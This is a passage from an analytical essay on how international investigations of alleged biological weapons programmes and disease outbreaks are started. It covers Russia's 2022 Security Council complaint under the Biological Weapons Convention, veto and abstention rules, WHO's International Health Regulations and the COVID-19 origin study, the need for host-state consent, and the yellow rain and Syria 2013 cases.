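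It was also unclear whether anyone would visit a laboratory. According to The Trench, the only hint of an on-site visit came when Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, spoke once of "dispatching" the commission. A visit would have needed Kyiv's permission, even in areas that Russian troops occupied. Evidence from laboratories that those troops had already searched would have had doubtful forensic value.

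Russia held two rounds of talks on the text. According to *Ukraine* (2022) by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, some members wanted a precise mandate, structure and working methods because the first Article VI investigation would set a precedent for later ones. Russia apparently did not take up the suggestion, and it put the original draft to a vote on 2 November.

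Russia and China voted for it at a 42-minute meeting. France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, and all ten elected members abstained.

Mexico abstained because, its representative said, a party alleging a breach has to provide evidence to activate the next step, and Russia had not done so in the debate or in the talks on the draft, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance* (2022). He added that no commission could realistically complete the investigation in 28 days. Ghana wanted "a compelling prima facie case", meaning evidence strong enough to justify an investigation unless someone rebuts it. Norway saw no probable cause for further steps, and objected that Russia had both made the complaint and drafted the Council's response to it.

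In effect, these governments supplied the standard of proof that Article VI lacks. The standard is sensible but fragile, because their wording differed and a future Council with other members could apply a higher or lower one.

Other members were more concerned about procedure. The United Arab Emirates wanted broad agreement on the "triggers and modalities" of Article VI before anyone used it. India and Brazil called for a binding verification protocol, which would mean the Council no longer handled such questions. Gabon had asked on 27 October for a transparent and impartial inquiry into Russia's charges, but it too abstained.

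Two of the ten abstaining states, Ireland and Albania, rejected the charges about as firmly as the three governments that voted no. The Trench suggests that the ten followed a common strategy, which would explain why states with such different views all abstained. With ten abstentions, the draft could get at most five votes in favor, whatever the permanent members did.

### Why the veto did not decide the vote

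The draft received two votes in favour, seven short of the nine it needed, so it would have failed even if France, the United Kingdom and the United States had not voted against it. A permanent member's negative vote counts as a veto only if the draft would otherwise have passed. Security Council Report therefore does not count the three negative votes as vetoes. They would have been vetoes if seven of the elected members had voted in favour.

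The Trench instead infers that the Council was treating the matter as procedural, because its president announced that the draft had failed to obtain the required number of votes and did not mention a negative vote by a permanent member. But a substantive draft with two votes in favour would also fail for lack of votes, so the announcement fits both readings. If the inference were right, no permanent member could ever veto an Article VI investigation, and one president's wording is weak evidence for such a large change.

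The Council was probably right to reject this complaint. UN disarmament officials had told it repeatedly that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, and Russia had offered little beyond what had failed to persuade most governments in September. Russia had a point when it replied that these officials relied on Ukraine's own declarations and could not check them. Nobody has independently inspected the laboratories as a result of the complaint, so the Council's judgement rests on the weakness of Russia's case.

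The Council's vote in 2022 screened out a weak complaint, but it could not show whether the Council would act on a strong one against a permanent member.

After the defeat, Russia blamed "the usual colonialist mentality" of Western countries, according to the UN Security Council's record of the meeting. It raised its charges again at the review conference in December, but the conference left them out of its final document. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, found that Russia was still repeating them in every forum on biological weapons in 2023. An investigation might not have changed that. France, the United Kingdom and the United States suggested that Moscow would reject any finding it disliked. But an investigation would have given other governments something better than the denials of the accused to set against the charge.

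### Whether an accused member may vote

A permanent member can normally veto an investigation of itself. There is, however, a respectable legal argument that it may not. Article 27(3) of the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council takes decisions under Chapter VI. Kato (2025), in *Revitalizing the obligatory abstention rule in the UN Security Council*, notes that this *obligatory abstention rule* applies to permanent members too. Applied to an Article VI complaint, the argument has five premises:

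1. Opening an investigation is a decision of substance.
2. The Council takes that decision under Chapter VI, because Article 34 belongs to that chapter.
3. A complaint that one state has breached the Convention concerns a dispute.
4. The accused state is a party to that dispute.
5. The obligatory abstention rule is still law.

If all five are true, the accused state has to abstain, and so does the complainant if it sits on the Council. Neither could then veto the investigation.

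An accused state gains nothing by arguing that the decision is procedural, because neither the abstention rule nor the veto applies to procedural decisions.

It has more to gain by denying that the Council is acting under Chapter VI, because the Council has also opened investigations under Chapter VII, where parties to a dispute may vote. This objection would have been weak in the 2022 case, because Russia's draft had no Chapter VII language, did not link the laboratories to the war, and proposed only the kind of fact-finding that Article 34 describes. But members could disagree about which chapter a more ambiguous draft came under.

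The Charter also distinguishes a dispute from a "situation", and members have often avoided the abstention rule by calling the matter a situation. That would be hard to argue about an Article VI complaint, in which one government accuses another of breaking the Convention. It would be much easier after an outbreak of unknown origin, when nobody has been accused, so the rule is least useful in those cases.

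A bigger problem is that only parties to the dispute have to abstain, so a permanent member can still be protected by the veto of a reliable ally among the other four. In 2022 the United States and Russia were the obvious parties on the Council. If both had abstained, either France or the United Kingdom could still have vetoed a draft that otherwise had enough votes to pass.

Whether the rule is still law depends on how one reads the Council's practice. Members abstained under it about a dozen times between 1946 and 1960, including the United Kingdom in 1947 over the Corfu Channel and India and Pakistan in the early 1950s over their own dispute. Members mostly stopped after 1960. In 1976 France vetoed a draft resolution about its referendum on the island of Mayotte, and when others objected, the Council's president told them they should have challenged France's right to vote beforehand. In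 February 2022 Russia vetoed a draft deploring its invasion of Ukraine. Only Norway remarked that Russia should have abstained, and only after the vote.

A legal rule can sometimes lapse through long neglect, but usually only if states accept that it has lapsed, and they have not accepted this about the abstention rule. Libya invoked the rule in 1992, Ukraine complained in 2016 that members were ignoring it, and Germany accused Russia of violating it in 2023. Even members that voted in their own disputes have usually argued that the rule did not apply to the case, which suggests that they still consider it to be in force.

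The International Court of Justice held in its 1971 opinion on Namibia that before a member must abstain as a party to a dispute, the Council must determine that a dispute exists and that the member is a party to it. The permanent members claim a veto over such preliminary questions too. Diplomats call this the *double veto*, because a member can first veto the view that a question is procedural and then veto the proposal itself. An accused permanent member could therefore block the finding that would oblige it to abstain.

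Andreas Zimmermann, an international lawyer, argues that the double veto must stop at this point, since otherwise the abstention rule would be pointless. That seems logically right, but the Council has never put it to a vote. Hans Kelsen, a leading legal theorist, argued in 1950 that the Council should not count a vote that a member had no right to cast. To do this, the other permanent members would have to declare a resolution adopted over a fellow permanent member's objection, knowing that their own votes might go uncounted next time.

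The United States had an unusually easy opportunity to revive the rule in 2022. Russia's draft was certain to fail, so Washington could have abstained, cited Article 27(3) and challenged Moscow to do the same, but it voted instead. Abstaining would have set a precedent that others could use against the United States, and no permanent member has much interest in creating one.

Even if the abstention rule were revived, it would help only with finding the facts. If investigators confirmed a breach and the Council moved on to sanctions under Chapter VII, a permanent member found in breach could veto them. I don't think that is a fatal objection, since a credible public finding has some value without sanctions, but the rule is a poor basis for getting investigators into a permanent member's laboratories.

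### Waiving the veto, and the allegations of 1952

During the negotiations on the Convention, someone suggested a simpler solution, in which the permanent members would promise not to use the veto, at least on decisions to investigate a suspected breach. The suggestion failed. It would have gone further than the abstention rule, because it would have bound the allies of the accused and the accuser as well as the two states themselves.

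A veto had already stopped the Council from backing an investigation in 1952. During the Korean War that year, North Korea and China alleged that US-led UN forces had used biological weapons. The United States denied it and proposed that the International Committee of the Red Cross investigate. On 3 July, ten of the Council's then eleven members voted for the proposal, but the Soviet Union vetoed it. Six days later, it also vetoed a US draft resolution to treat the charges as false.

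In this case the accused state wanted an investigation, and an ally of the accusers stopped it. The abstention rule might well not have helped, because the Soviet Union, though it had promoted the charges, could have argued that the dispute was between the United States and the two governments that made them. A waiver by all five permanent members would have kept the Council from blocking the Red Cross inquiry. The investigators would still have needed access to the places where the attacks had supposedly happened, and the accusers controlled most of those.

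The 1952 and 2022 votes make an instructive pair:

| | 1952 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Accusers | North Korea and China | Russia |
| Accused | United States | United States and Ukraine |
| Who proposed the investigation | The accused | The accuser |
| Proposed investigators | International Committee of the Red Cross | All 15 Council members |
| Vote | 10 for, 1 against | 2 for, 3 against, 10 abstaining |
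| Reason it failed | Soviet veto | Too few votes |

Waiving the veto over fact-finding would have changed the result in 1952 but not in 2022. It is also the less alarming reform for the permanent members, because they would keep the veto over sanctions. France and Mexico have similarly proposed that permanent members voluntarily suspend their vetoes in cases of mass atrocities. A government could easily break a voluntary promise, but doing so to block an investigation would at least attract attention.

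### Rules for the next complaint

Even if the Council voted to investigate, it would have no agreed way of doing so. In 2021 and 2022, Russia proposed that government experts write rules for Article VI investigations, which would have filled this gap. Considered alone, the idea has merit, because Ebo's statement and the United Arab Emirates' objections both point to the same gap, and it is better to settle who investigates and for how long before a state is accused.

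Russia weakened its own case. Its October 2022 draft left out the kind of detail it had wanted experts to write, and Russia did not add any when other members asked. Good rules for Article VI could improve an investigation the Council had approved, but would not make the Council more likely to approve one.

The Trench proposes that the parties decide whether a permanent member may submit a draft resolution along with its complaint. A party without a seat on the Council cannot do so and would need a member to submit a draft on its behalf. Such a rule would make the process modestly fairer.

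Its other, riskier suggestion is that the parties rule out evidence in an Article VI complaint if an earlier consultative meeting found that evidence insufficient or inconclusive. This would have stopped Russia from reusing its dossier. But a consultative meeting works by consensus, so an accused state can always block agreement. If the rule treated a lack of agreement as a finding against the evidence, a guilty government could disqualify a sound case. The parties could avoid this by instead asking the complainant to answer the rebuttals it has already received, which is closer to what Mexico and Norway wanted.

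### The working group of 2023 to 2026

The parties have meanwhile spent four years trying to strengthen the Convention more broadly. The review conference of December 2022 set up a working group, open to all parties, with compliance and verification as one of its seven topics. This was something of a breakthrough, because talks on verification had been deadlocked since the United States rejected a draft protocol in 2001. The group had 15 working days a year and could decide only by consensus.

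The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which its Brazilian chair submitted in October, recommends creating a second working group to develop compliance and verification measures, but does not propose a new triggering rule. The second group would examine on-site and off-site verification, mandatory declarations and the possible creation of a dedicated organisation. It would also consider investigative measures "able to rapidly and credibly look into allegations" of a breach, while protecting national security information and commercial secrets.

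The draft does not specify who could request such an investigation, what evidence they would need or who would decide. It does specify that the second group would also work by consensus and would report to the review conference after next. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports from the talks, puts that conference in 2032.

The parties had hoped to finish the report in December 2025 but did not, so they added a session in February 2026. By the end of the next session, in August, they had agreed on 93.5% of the text, formally or in informal talks. That included almost all the detailed points on compliance, after the Dutch diplomat leading those talks offered a compromise that borrowed language from the Convention's basic ban. Delegates had been arguing over what the second group should discuss and whether any measures could be legally binding.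 The United States had raised questions about legally binding measures, and India wanted any verification to apply equally to all parties. Russia and Iran had raised objections in the group's recent sessions.

The 93.5% overstates how close the delegates are to agreement. They approve each paragraph provisionally, and nobody is committed to any of it unless they later approve the whole report. The chair had also set aside some of the hardest questions, including what role consensus should play in the bodies the report would create. In August he suggested finding parts of the package that the 2027 review conference could put into effect at once, so the parties would not have to wait until 2032.

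The working group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish the report. Guterres told the delegates by video that the Convention provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The parties then had only provisional wording on compliance, most of it about further talks.

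Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that the whole process could implode if they failed. CBW Events reports that individual delegates have wondered whether to take the work to another forum, and suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol as the obvious one. Moving the work there might improve investigations of alleged attacks, which the Secretary-General can already order without a vote. It would not help a government that suspects a secret weapons programme, because the Protocol bans only use. That government would still need nine votes in the Security Council and no veto from a permanent member.

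## Investigation by invitation: the World Health Organization

The World Health Organization can ask a government about an outbreak without a vote, a complaint or an accusation. A newspaper report may be enough reason to ask. WHO can also offer help on its own initiative, but its teams enter a country only when the government requests them or accepts the offer.

Governments amended the International Health Regulations in 2024. The new text took effect on 19 September 2025 and applies to 182 of the 196 parties, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations*. The United States rejected the amendments, so an older version still applies to outbreaks there. The two versions' provisions for launching an inquiry differ mainly in a few verbs.

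### From a first report to an offer of help

The ordinary route starts with the host state, which under Article 6 must notify WHO of any event that may amount to an international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. The state must then keep sending details, including laboratory results and the source of the risk "where possible". If the event is unexpected or unusual, Article 7 requires the state to provide all relevant public health information, whatever the event's origin. Formally, a government must already give WHO much of the evidence that an origin study would need. But it could argue that a laboratory's safety audits or staff medical records are not public health information, a term the Regulations do not define.

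Under Article 8, a government that does not yet know what it is dealing with can consult WHO before an event qualifies for notification and ask for help in assessing its evidence. Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention is poorly suited to a worried government in this position, but Article 8 suits it well if the outbreak is on its own territory.

Outsiders can start the process too. A state that finds evidence of a health risk abroad, in travellers, insects or imported goods, should tell WHO within 24 hours if practicable, and does not have to accuse anyone. WHO may also take up reports from journalists, doctors or laboratories, but before acting on them it must consult the host state and try to get them verified. WHO may keep a source confidential only where it can justify doing so, which could discourage a hospital doctor in a secretive country from reporting.

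In the text that WHO sent to governments in 2024, *verification* means that the government itself informs WHO about the status of an event, whereas in arms control it usually means that outsiders check what a government has declared. WHO can therefore insist on an answer but has no right to check it on site.

When WHO has information about an event that its officials judge might be an international emergency, Article 10 requires it to offer to work with the host state. The offer covers assessing how far the disease might spread, whether it might disrupt travel and trade, and whether the control measures are adequate. It does not mention the disease's origin. WHO may propose sending international experts, but they would support the national authorities in assessing the site, so a government that accepts has not agreed to an independent investigation.

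| Step | Who sets it in motion | Time limit | What the host state can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Host state | 24 hours after its own assessment | Decide that the event does not qualify |
| Outside report | Another state, or any other source | 24 hours for states, if practicable | Nothing |
| Request for verification | WHO | 24 hours for a first reply | Control the content of the answer |
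| Offer to collaborate | WHO, which must make it | None | Decline |
| Visit | Host state, by asking or accepting | None | Refuse, delay or set terms |
| Sharing information after a refusal | WHO | None | Give its views |

### What a state must notify

Annex 2 of the Regulations contains the test that a state applies to events on its territory. It sorts them into three groups:

- **Always notify.** This group covers even a single case of smallpox, polio caused by a wild virus, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza.
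- **Always assess.** These diseases include cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever and haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola.
- **Assess if it could be of international concern.** This group takes in everything else, including events of unknown cause. In 2024 governments added a mention of clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown or novel cause, presumably with COVID-19 in mind.

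For the second and third groups, the state answers four questions. Is the impact on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk of international spread? Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade? If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify WHO.

Two yeses are fairly easy to reach. According to the annex's non-binding examples, an event is unusual if the germ or the source is unknown. Requests for information from foreign officials or the international media are enough for a yes on travel and trade. An unexplained outbreak could therefore become notifiable because foreign journalists ask about it, even if few people are ill.

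None of the four questions concerns fault, so a government can report that people have anthrax without admitting how they caught it. Notifying WHO therefore does the government much less harm than a confession would. The test's weakness is that the state under suspicion applies it. National authorities should be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, and the 24-hour period for notifying WHO starts only after that assessment. A local official who withholds a report delays the start of both periods.

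Governments can accept such a low threshold because a notification commits them only to supplying information. If two "yes" answers also meant admitting a foreign team, they would probably have insisted on a stricter test or would answer "no" more often.

### When the host state declines

If a state rejects the offer, WHO should, under Article 10, share what it knows with other governments when the size of the risk justifies this, while still encouraging the host state to accept. Before the 2024 amendments, the Regulations provided only that WHO "may" share this information. The change makes it harder for WHO to justify withholding it, but WHO must still take the host state's views into account.

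Publicity can put pressure on a government that fears for its trade and tourism, but the same fear gives it a reason to hide an outbreak. When a state supplies information in confidence, the Regulations generally bar WHO from passing it on to all the other parties until WHO has declared an emergency, confirmed international spread, or found that local control measures are likely to fail.

WHO cannot impose a penalty after that. If it disagrees with a state about what the Regulations require, the dispute goes to the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states. Two states in dispute can negotiate or jointly ask WHO's Director-General to settle it, and arbitration is compulsory only between states that have accepted it. The 2024 amendments created a committee to help states carry out the Regulations, but governments specified that it be "non-adversarial, non-punitive". The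 committee might help a country that lacks laboratories, but it would not do much to make a country with good laboratories open their records.

### Declaring an emergency is a different power

The Director-General does have one power that a host state cannot block. He can declare a *public health emergency of international concern*, the formal name for an outbreak that threatens other countries and may need a coordinated response. He first consults the host state. If the two do not agree within 48 hours, he seeks the views of an Emergency Committee of outside experts and then makes the decision himself. The host state may put its case to the committee, which should include at least one expert it has nominated, but it cannot postpone the meeting.

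A declaration lets the Director-General issue temporary recommendations on matters such as travel, which the Regulations define as non-binding advice. It also lets WHO share confidential information and offer the host state more help, including with on-site assessments. Since the amendments took effect in September 2025, the Director-General can go further and declare a *pandemic emergency* for a communicable disease that is overwhelming health systems and disrupting societies in several countries, or is likely to do so. Neither declaration gives WHO a right to enter the host state.

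Declaring an emergency also takes different evidence from establishing an origin. For a declaration, the Director-General has to judge how an outbreak may develop, and he can often do so from case counts and reports from other countries. Investigators tracing an origin have to reconstruct what happened before anyone noticed the outbreak, and the host state holds most of that evidence.

The Regulations set out no procedure for an origin study, so WHO had no set way to begin one when governments wanted to know where COVID-19 came from. WHO can look for the first patients, the animals that may have carried a germ and the routes by which it spread. It has no mandate to establish facts beyond such epidemiological questions, according to *The Covid19 pandemic in the nexus of biological weapons control*. For example, it could ask whether a laboratory infection started an outbreak, but not who ordered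 the research or why.

### COVID-19 as a test

| Date | Step | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | WHO learns of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan | – |
| 30 January 2020 | Director-General declares an international emergency | 30 |
| 19 May 2020 | World Health Assembly asks for work on the source of the virus | 110 |
| 31 July 2020 | WHO and China agree terms for the study | 73 |
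| 14 January 2021 | International team arrives in Wuhan | 167 |
| 30 March 2021 | WHO publishes the joint report | 75 |
| 16 July 2021 | WHO proposes a second phase in China | 108 |
| 22 July 2021 | China rejects the proposal | 6 |

The steps WHO controls went fairly quickly. It picked up a public notice from Wuhan's health authorities on 31 December and asked China for verification the next day. China replied on 3 January, about a day late. The Emergency Committee was split when it met on 22 and 23 January. It met again a week later, and Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency.

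China also let foreign experts in early when they came to help with the response. The policy paper *SARS-CoV-2* describes two joint missions with WHO, in late January and mid-February 2020. The first visited facilities in Hubei, the province around Wuhan. The team that came to study the origin of the virus arrived 350 days after the declaration. The same consent rule applied to both kinds of visit, so the delay seems to have had more to do with the purpose of the visit than with a general reluctance to admit foreigners.

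Governments formally asked for an origin study only after the first 110 of those days had passed. The Assembly normally meets once a year, in May. Australia called for an independent inquiry in April 2020, which angered China, and governments settled on softer wording. In resolution 73.1, the Assembly asked the Director-General to work with countries and other agencies to find the animal source of the virus and how it reached people, including through collaborative field missions. China joined the consensus. The resolution set no date for a visit and did not mention laboratories.

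WHO and China then took 73 days to agree on terms. Two WHO experts went to China in July to prepare the study. Under the terms, Chinese scientists would do much of the first round of work, which the international team would review and build on with them. China therefore influenced the design of the study as well as its start.

The longest delay, 167 days, came after the two sides had agreed on terms. WHO assembled a team, which first met its Chinese counterparts online on 30 October, 91 days after the agreement, and arrived 76 days after that. On 5 January 2021, with some members already on their way, Tedros complained publicly that China had not finalised their permission to enter. Recruitment and pandemic travel rules explain some of the wait, though it is hard to say how much. But the team arrived 240 days after the Assembly's request, and nothing in the Regulations obliged China to move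 faster.

The team spent its first two weeks in quarantine and then had about two weeks for visits and meetings. Quicker access would not have preserved all the evidence, because the Chinese authorities closed and disinfected the Huanan market, where many of the first known patients worked or shopped, on 1 January 2020, a day after WHO heard of the outbreak. Quicker access might have helped more with patient records, stored blood samples and the memories of market traders.

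### The second phase that did not happen

The joint report rated a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely". Tedros said on the day of publication that this possibility needed further investigation. In July he proposed a second phase that included audits of laboratories in the area where the first cases had appeared. Zeng Yixin, a deputy head of China's National Health Commission, rejected the proposal six days later, objecting in particular to its attention to a laboratory breach.

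China had an argument for refusing. It had joined a consensus on a collaborative search for an animal source, and WHO was now asking to audit its laboratories while US intelligence agencies looked into the same suspicion. Beijing wanted the next studies to look at other countries. China could have refused even without a good argument, because it had consented only to the first phase and the second required fresh consent. WHO could take no step beyond a public appeal. *Public health round-up* records that on 12 August WHO called for the politics to be taken out of the search, which it said should not be about attributing blame.

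WHO has since relied on requests. It asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, and information about research and safety conditions in the city's laboratories. According to WHO (2025), it had received none of this by June 2025. Its scientific advisory group on pathogen origins, which can recommend studies but cannot order access, had to work mostly from published research.

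WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), the result of that work, found that most of the available evidence favours natural spread from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. It could neither establish nor rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not supplied the health records of laboratory staff or the documents on safety practices. WHO also asked Germany and the United States for information, including data behind government reports on the origin, but did not get everything it needed.

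The need for consent slowed the inquiry and let the host state influence which explanations anyone could test. The missing records weaken the case for both explanations. China has failed to provide the tracing of farmed and traded wildlife that could confirm an animal source, so withheld laboratory evidence alone does not explain why the animal explanation looks stronger. The gaps weaken the laboratory hypothesis more, though, because most of the evidence that could settle it is in the files of a few institutions.

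### The 2024 framework for origin studies

On 4 September 2024 WHO published a global framework for investigating the origins of new and re-emerging pathogens. WHO (2024) called it the first unified and structured approach and a "how-to" guide for scientists and public health authorities. It includes advice on when and how to begin an investigation, and on the staff, laboratories and surveillance a country needs.

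The framework has six parts, which Vision IAS (2024), an Indian exam-preparation service, lists in a summary:

1. Early investigation of the first known cases and clusters
2. Studies of how the disease behaves in people
3. Studies of contact between people and animals, to find possible animal hosts
4. Searches for insect carriers or other sources of infection
5. Genetic studies, to find earlier strains and trace how the germ evolved
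6. Biosafety and biosecurity studies, to find out whether a breach during research led to the first cases

The sixth part is the most useful politically. In 2021 China could treat a request to audit laboratories as an insult aimed at China alone. The same request would imply much less if every country examined the laboratories near each unexplained outbreak. That depends on countries making a habit of it during outbreaks that nobody disputes.

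WHO presented the laboratory studies as a way to confirm or exclude an *unintentional* breach. It did not offer the framework as a method for investigating an attack, which would fall to the Secretary-General's mechanism. An attack can look like an accident at first, so a study under the framework might give a government grounds to report an alleged attack to the Secretary-General, but the study would not start that procedure.

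The framework also leaves the triggering rule unchanged, so WHO teams still need an invitation. It advises countries on when to begin an investigation themselves, but a government that ignores this advice breaks no rule.

Tedros suggested that the search for the origins of COVID-19 might have been less contentious and more successful if the framework had existed at the time. He may be right about the first few weeks, when a checklist could have prompted Chinese investigators to sample more animals and preserve more records. But the framework would probably not have changed the outcome in July 2021, because China already knew which studies WHO wanted. Nine months after publishing the framework, WHO was still waiting for the same laboratory records.

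### The Pandemic Agreement

After COVID-19, governments also negotiated the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty that WHO describes as legally binding. The World Health Assembly adopted it on 20 May 2025. It deals mainly with preventing pandemics, preparing for them and sharing medical products. It does not give WHO the right to send investigators into a country without its consent.

However, a clause in the Agreement bars the parties from interpreting it as giving WHO's secretariat, or its Director-General, any authority to direct or change a country's laws or policies, or to require a country to take specific actions. The clause's examples are travel bans, vaccination mandates and lockdowns, which reflect fears raised by the treaty's opponents, but its general wording is broader. The Director-General therefore could not use the Agreement to order a country to admit a team or open a laboratory,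 since that would be requiring a specific action.

The clause limits WHO officials but does not stop governments from accepting a duty of access among themselves, which they could do in a later treaty or by amending the Health Regulations. Some have proposed short-notice access. During the negotiations on both texts, however, governments mostly wanted to reassure their voters that WHO would not gain power over them.

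The Agreement is not yet in force, and no country can sign it until the Assembly adopts an annex on sharing pathogens and the resulting benefits. Governments missed their May 2026 deadline for finishing the annex. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September they were still discussing which pathogens it should cover, which laboratories and databases should take part, and what a country must do when it detects such a pathogen. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that in November they committed to having it ready for the May 2027 Assembly. Sixty countries must then ratify the Agreement before it takes effect.

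The annex could matter more to origin studies than the Agreement itself. It would set up a system for rapidly sharing dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences. WHO has spent years asking China for sequences from early patients, among other things. A country that had joined the system might have to supply some of that material without anyone proposing a visit. WHO would still have to ask for laboratories' staff health records and safety documents.

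## Whether the host country must agree

When China rejected a second phase of the COVID-19 study in July 2021, WHO could only ask it to reconsider. Cases like this suggest that host consent matters more than any rule about who may request an investigation or decide on one. But "consent" can mean several things, and a government can grant one while withholding another.

*Consent to the inquiry* is the host state's agreement that an investigation should take place. *Consent to entry* is its agreement to let a team into the country, which is the strict meaning of host consent. A *prior duty to cooperate* is a promise the state made, usually by joining a treaty, before anyone knew who would come under suspicion. *Access in practice* is what the team gets once it arrives, such as a visit to the site, samples and private conversations with witnesses.

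None of the four authorities legally needs the host state's consent to open an inquiry. The Secretary-General, for example, can appoint a team and send it to interview refugees in a neighbouring country while the accused government protests. The authorities differ more over entry and prior duties:

| Authority | Consent to the inquiry | Consent to entry | Prior duty to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
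| WHO | Not needed to demand information | Needed | Binding, but mainly a duty to supply information |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Not needed for a meeting or a complaint | Needed, unless the Security Council orders entry | Binding once the Council opens an investigation |
| Security Council | Not needed | Not needed if the Council orders entry under Chapter VII | Binding on all UN members |
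| Secretary-General's mechanism | Not needed | Needed | None, only a recommendation |

All four depend on access in practice, which no legal text can guarantee.

### Recommendations, promises and orders

Under paragraph 23 of the 1989 guidelines for the Secretary-General's mechanism, all member states "should grant rapid access" to the Secretary-General's team if he requests it. They also "should be called upon not to refuse", which implies that they are free to refuse.

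The experts who wrote the guidelines chose this wording deliberately. According to the 1989 United Nations report, they mainly debated how to get information in time, which depended partly on how firmly governments would commit themselves to receiving investigators. They endorsed the principle that any member state should permit an investigation on its territory if asked. But they also had to respect states' sovereign rights, and they recognised that each affected state could accept the guidelines or not, so they framed every provision as a recommendation.

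The six experts who drafted the guidelines served in a personal capacity and could not create obligations for governments. The General Assembly cannot do so in a matter like this either, because, as Jakob and colleagues point out, its resolutions do not bind member states. Its endorsement of the guidelines in 1990 therefore added political weight but did not oblige states to admit investigators.

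Even after consenting to entry, a government could slow the work at almost any point, because the team still depends on its cooperation. Under the guidelines, the host should protect and transport the team, let its equipment through customs without inspection, identify the victims and allow samples out of the country. The team should be free to move around and interview anyone it needs to, but it has to respect local law and settle the details of its programme with the authorities.

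Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention contains a firmer promise. Each party "undertakes" to cooperate with a Security Council investigation, and in a treaty that verb creates a binding duty. But the article does not mention entry into the country, access to sites or deadlines. An accused government could answer written questions, refuse all visits and maintain that it had cooperated, an argument nobody has yet tested.

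The Council can go further under Chapter VII of the UN Charter by ordering a state to admit inspectors and backing the order with sanctions or force. It must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter generally bars the UN from intervening in a state's domestic affairs, but exempts Chapter VII enforcement measures. This is the only route that legally removes the need for the state's consent to entry, and it requires nine Council votes and no veto.

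### Refusal: the "yellow rain" inquiry

In 1981 and 1982 the accused governments kept the Secretary-General's experts out of Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan, so the experts interviewed refugees in Thailand and Pakistan. Most of the alleged attacks in Laos were around a mountain about 80 km from the Thai border, so evidence from there had travelled a long way before the experts saw it.

*Report on UN Chemical Weapons (CW) Experts* (1982), a cable to Washington from the US Mission to the United Nations, reproduces the experts' conclusions in full. Because the experts could not enter the territories to collect samples or munitions, they had to rely on blood and urine from people who said they had been through an attack, and on material that others gave them.

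Little of the evidence was conclusive. Two refugees from the Hmong, a highland people of Laos, said that yellow powder had fallen on them two weeks earlier, but dermatologists found that they had a fungal skin infection at least three months old. Another refugee handed over granules that he said someone had used to poison food. The granules contained carbofuran, a highly toxic pesticide, but were probably an ordinary commercial product, and their origin was unclear. Governments had also submitted test results showing fungal toxins in the blood and urine of alleged victims. The experts accepted that the results were consistent with exposure to the toxins, but could not tell whether the exposure was natural or the result of an attack.

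The investigators concluded that the allegations were unproven, but that they "could not disregard the circumstantial evidence" that a toxic chemical might have been used in some instances. Both sides could therefore keep their existing views.

The explanation for the yellow powder came from elsewhere. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) describes how a scientist at Porton Down, the British defence laboratory, examined a sample under a microscope in January 1982 and found that it was mostly pollen. Laboratories in several countries found the same in at least 100 samples. In 1983 Thomas Seeley, a zoologist who had studied wild honeybees in Thailand, recognised the description of the yellow spots as bee faeces. In March 1984 he, Matthew Meselson and a Thai colleague watched a swarm near Chiang Mai drop hundreds of thousands of such spots over an acre or more, while flying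 too high to be seen easily. Some refugees who said they had witnessed attacks identified the droppings as the poison.

Meselson was not neutral, because he was a leading critic of the American allegation. But government laboratories in six countries, including the United States, also found that the yellow samples were indistinguishable from bee faeces. This removes the main physical evidence for a chemical attack in Laos and casts doubt on much of the testimony, though an attack of some kind could still have taken place.

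None of this work required entry to Laos. The bees also lived in Thailand, where the UN experts had been free to travel, and scientists from Nanjing University had already explained similar showers in eastern China in 1976. The refusal of entry kept the experts from checking particular villages, but it does not explain why they missed the bees. A team with full access but the same assumptions might have missed them too.

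### Invitation without entry: Syria in 2013

The Syrian government asked for an investigation itself, a day after an attack at Khan al-Asal, near Aleppo, for which it blamed rebels. The United Nations' *Identical letters dated 13 December 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013), which contain the investigators' final report, allow a fairly exact reconstruction of what followed:

| Date in 2013 | Step | Days since Syria's request |
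|---|---|---|
| 20 March | Syria asks for an investigation | 0 |
| 21 March | Secretary-General sets up a mission; France and the UK report further incidents | 1 |
| 2 April | Team assembles in The Hague | 13 |
| 7 April | Advance team arrives in Cyprus to wait | 18 |
| 12 May | Advance team leaves Cyprus | 53 |
| 24–25 July | UN officials hold talks in Damascus | 126 |
| 13–14 August | Both sides agree terms in an exchange of letters | 146 |
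| 18 August | Team arrives in Damascus | 151 |
| 26 August | Team begins work in Ghouta | 159 |

The two sides spent most of the five months agreeing terms. Ban Ki-moon, the Secretary-General, took one day to decide, and his team took another twelve days to assemble, well over the 48 hours in the guidelines. The team was in Damascus within four days of the agreement.

The dispute seems to have been about scope. Syria had requested an investigation of one incident, but had not consented to a wider one covering attacks that other governments reported and attributed to Syria. From March to May, UN officials repeatedly told Syria that the Secretary-General had to consider every credible allegation from any member state.

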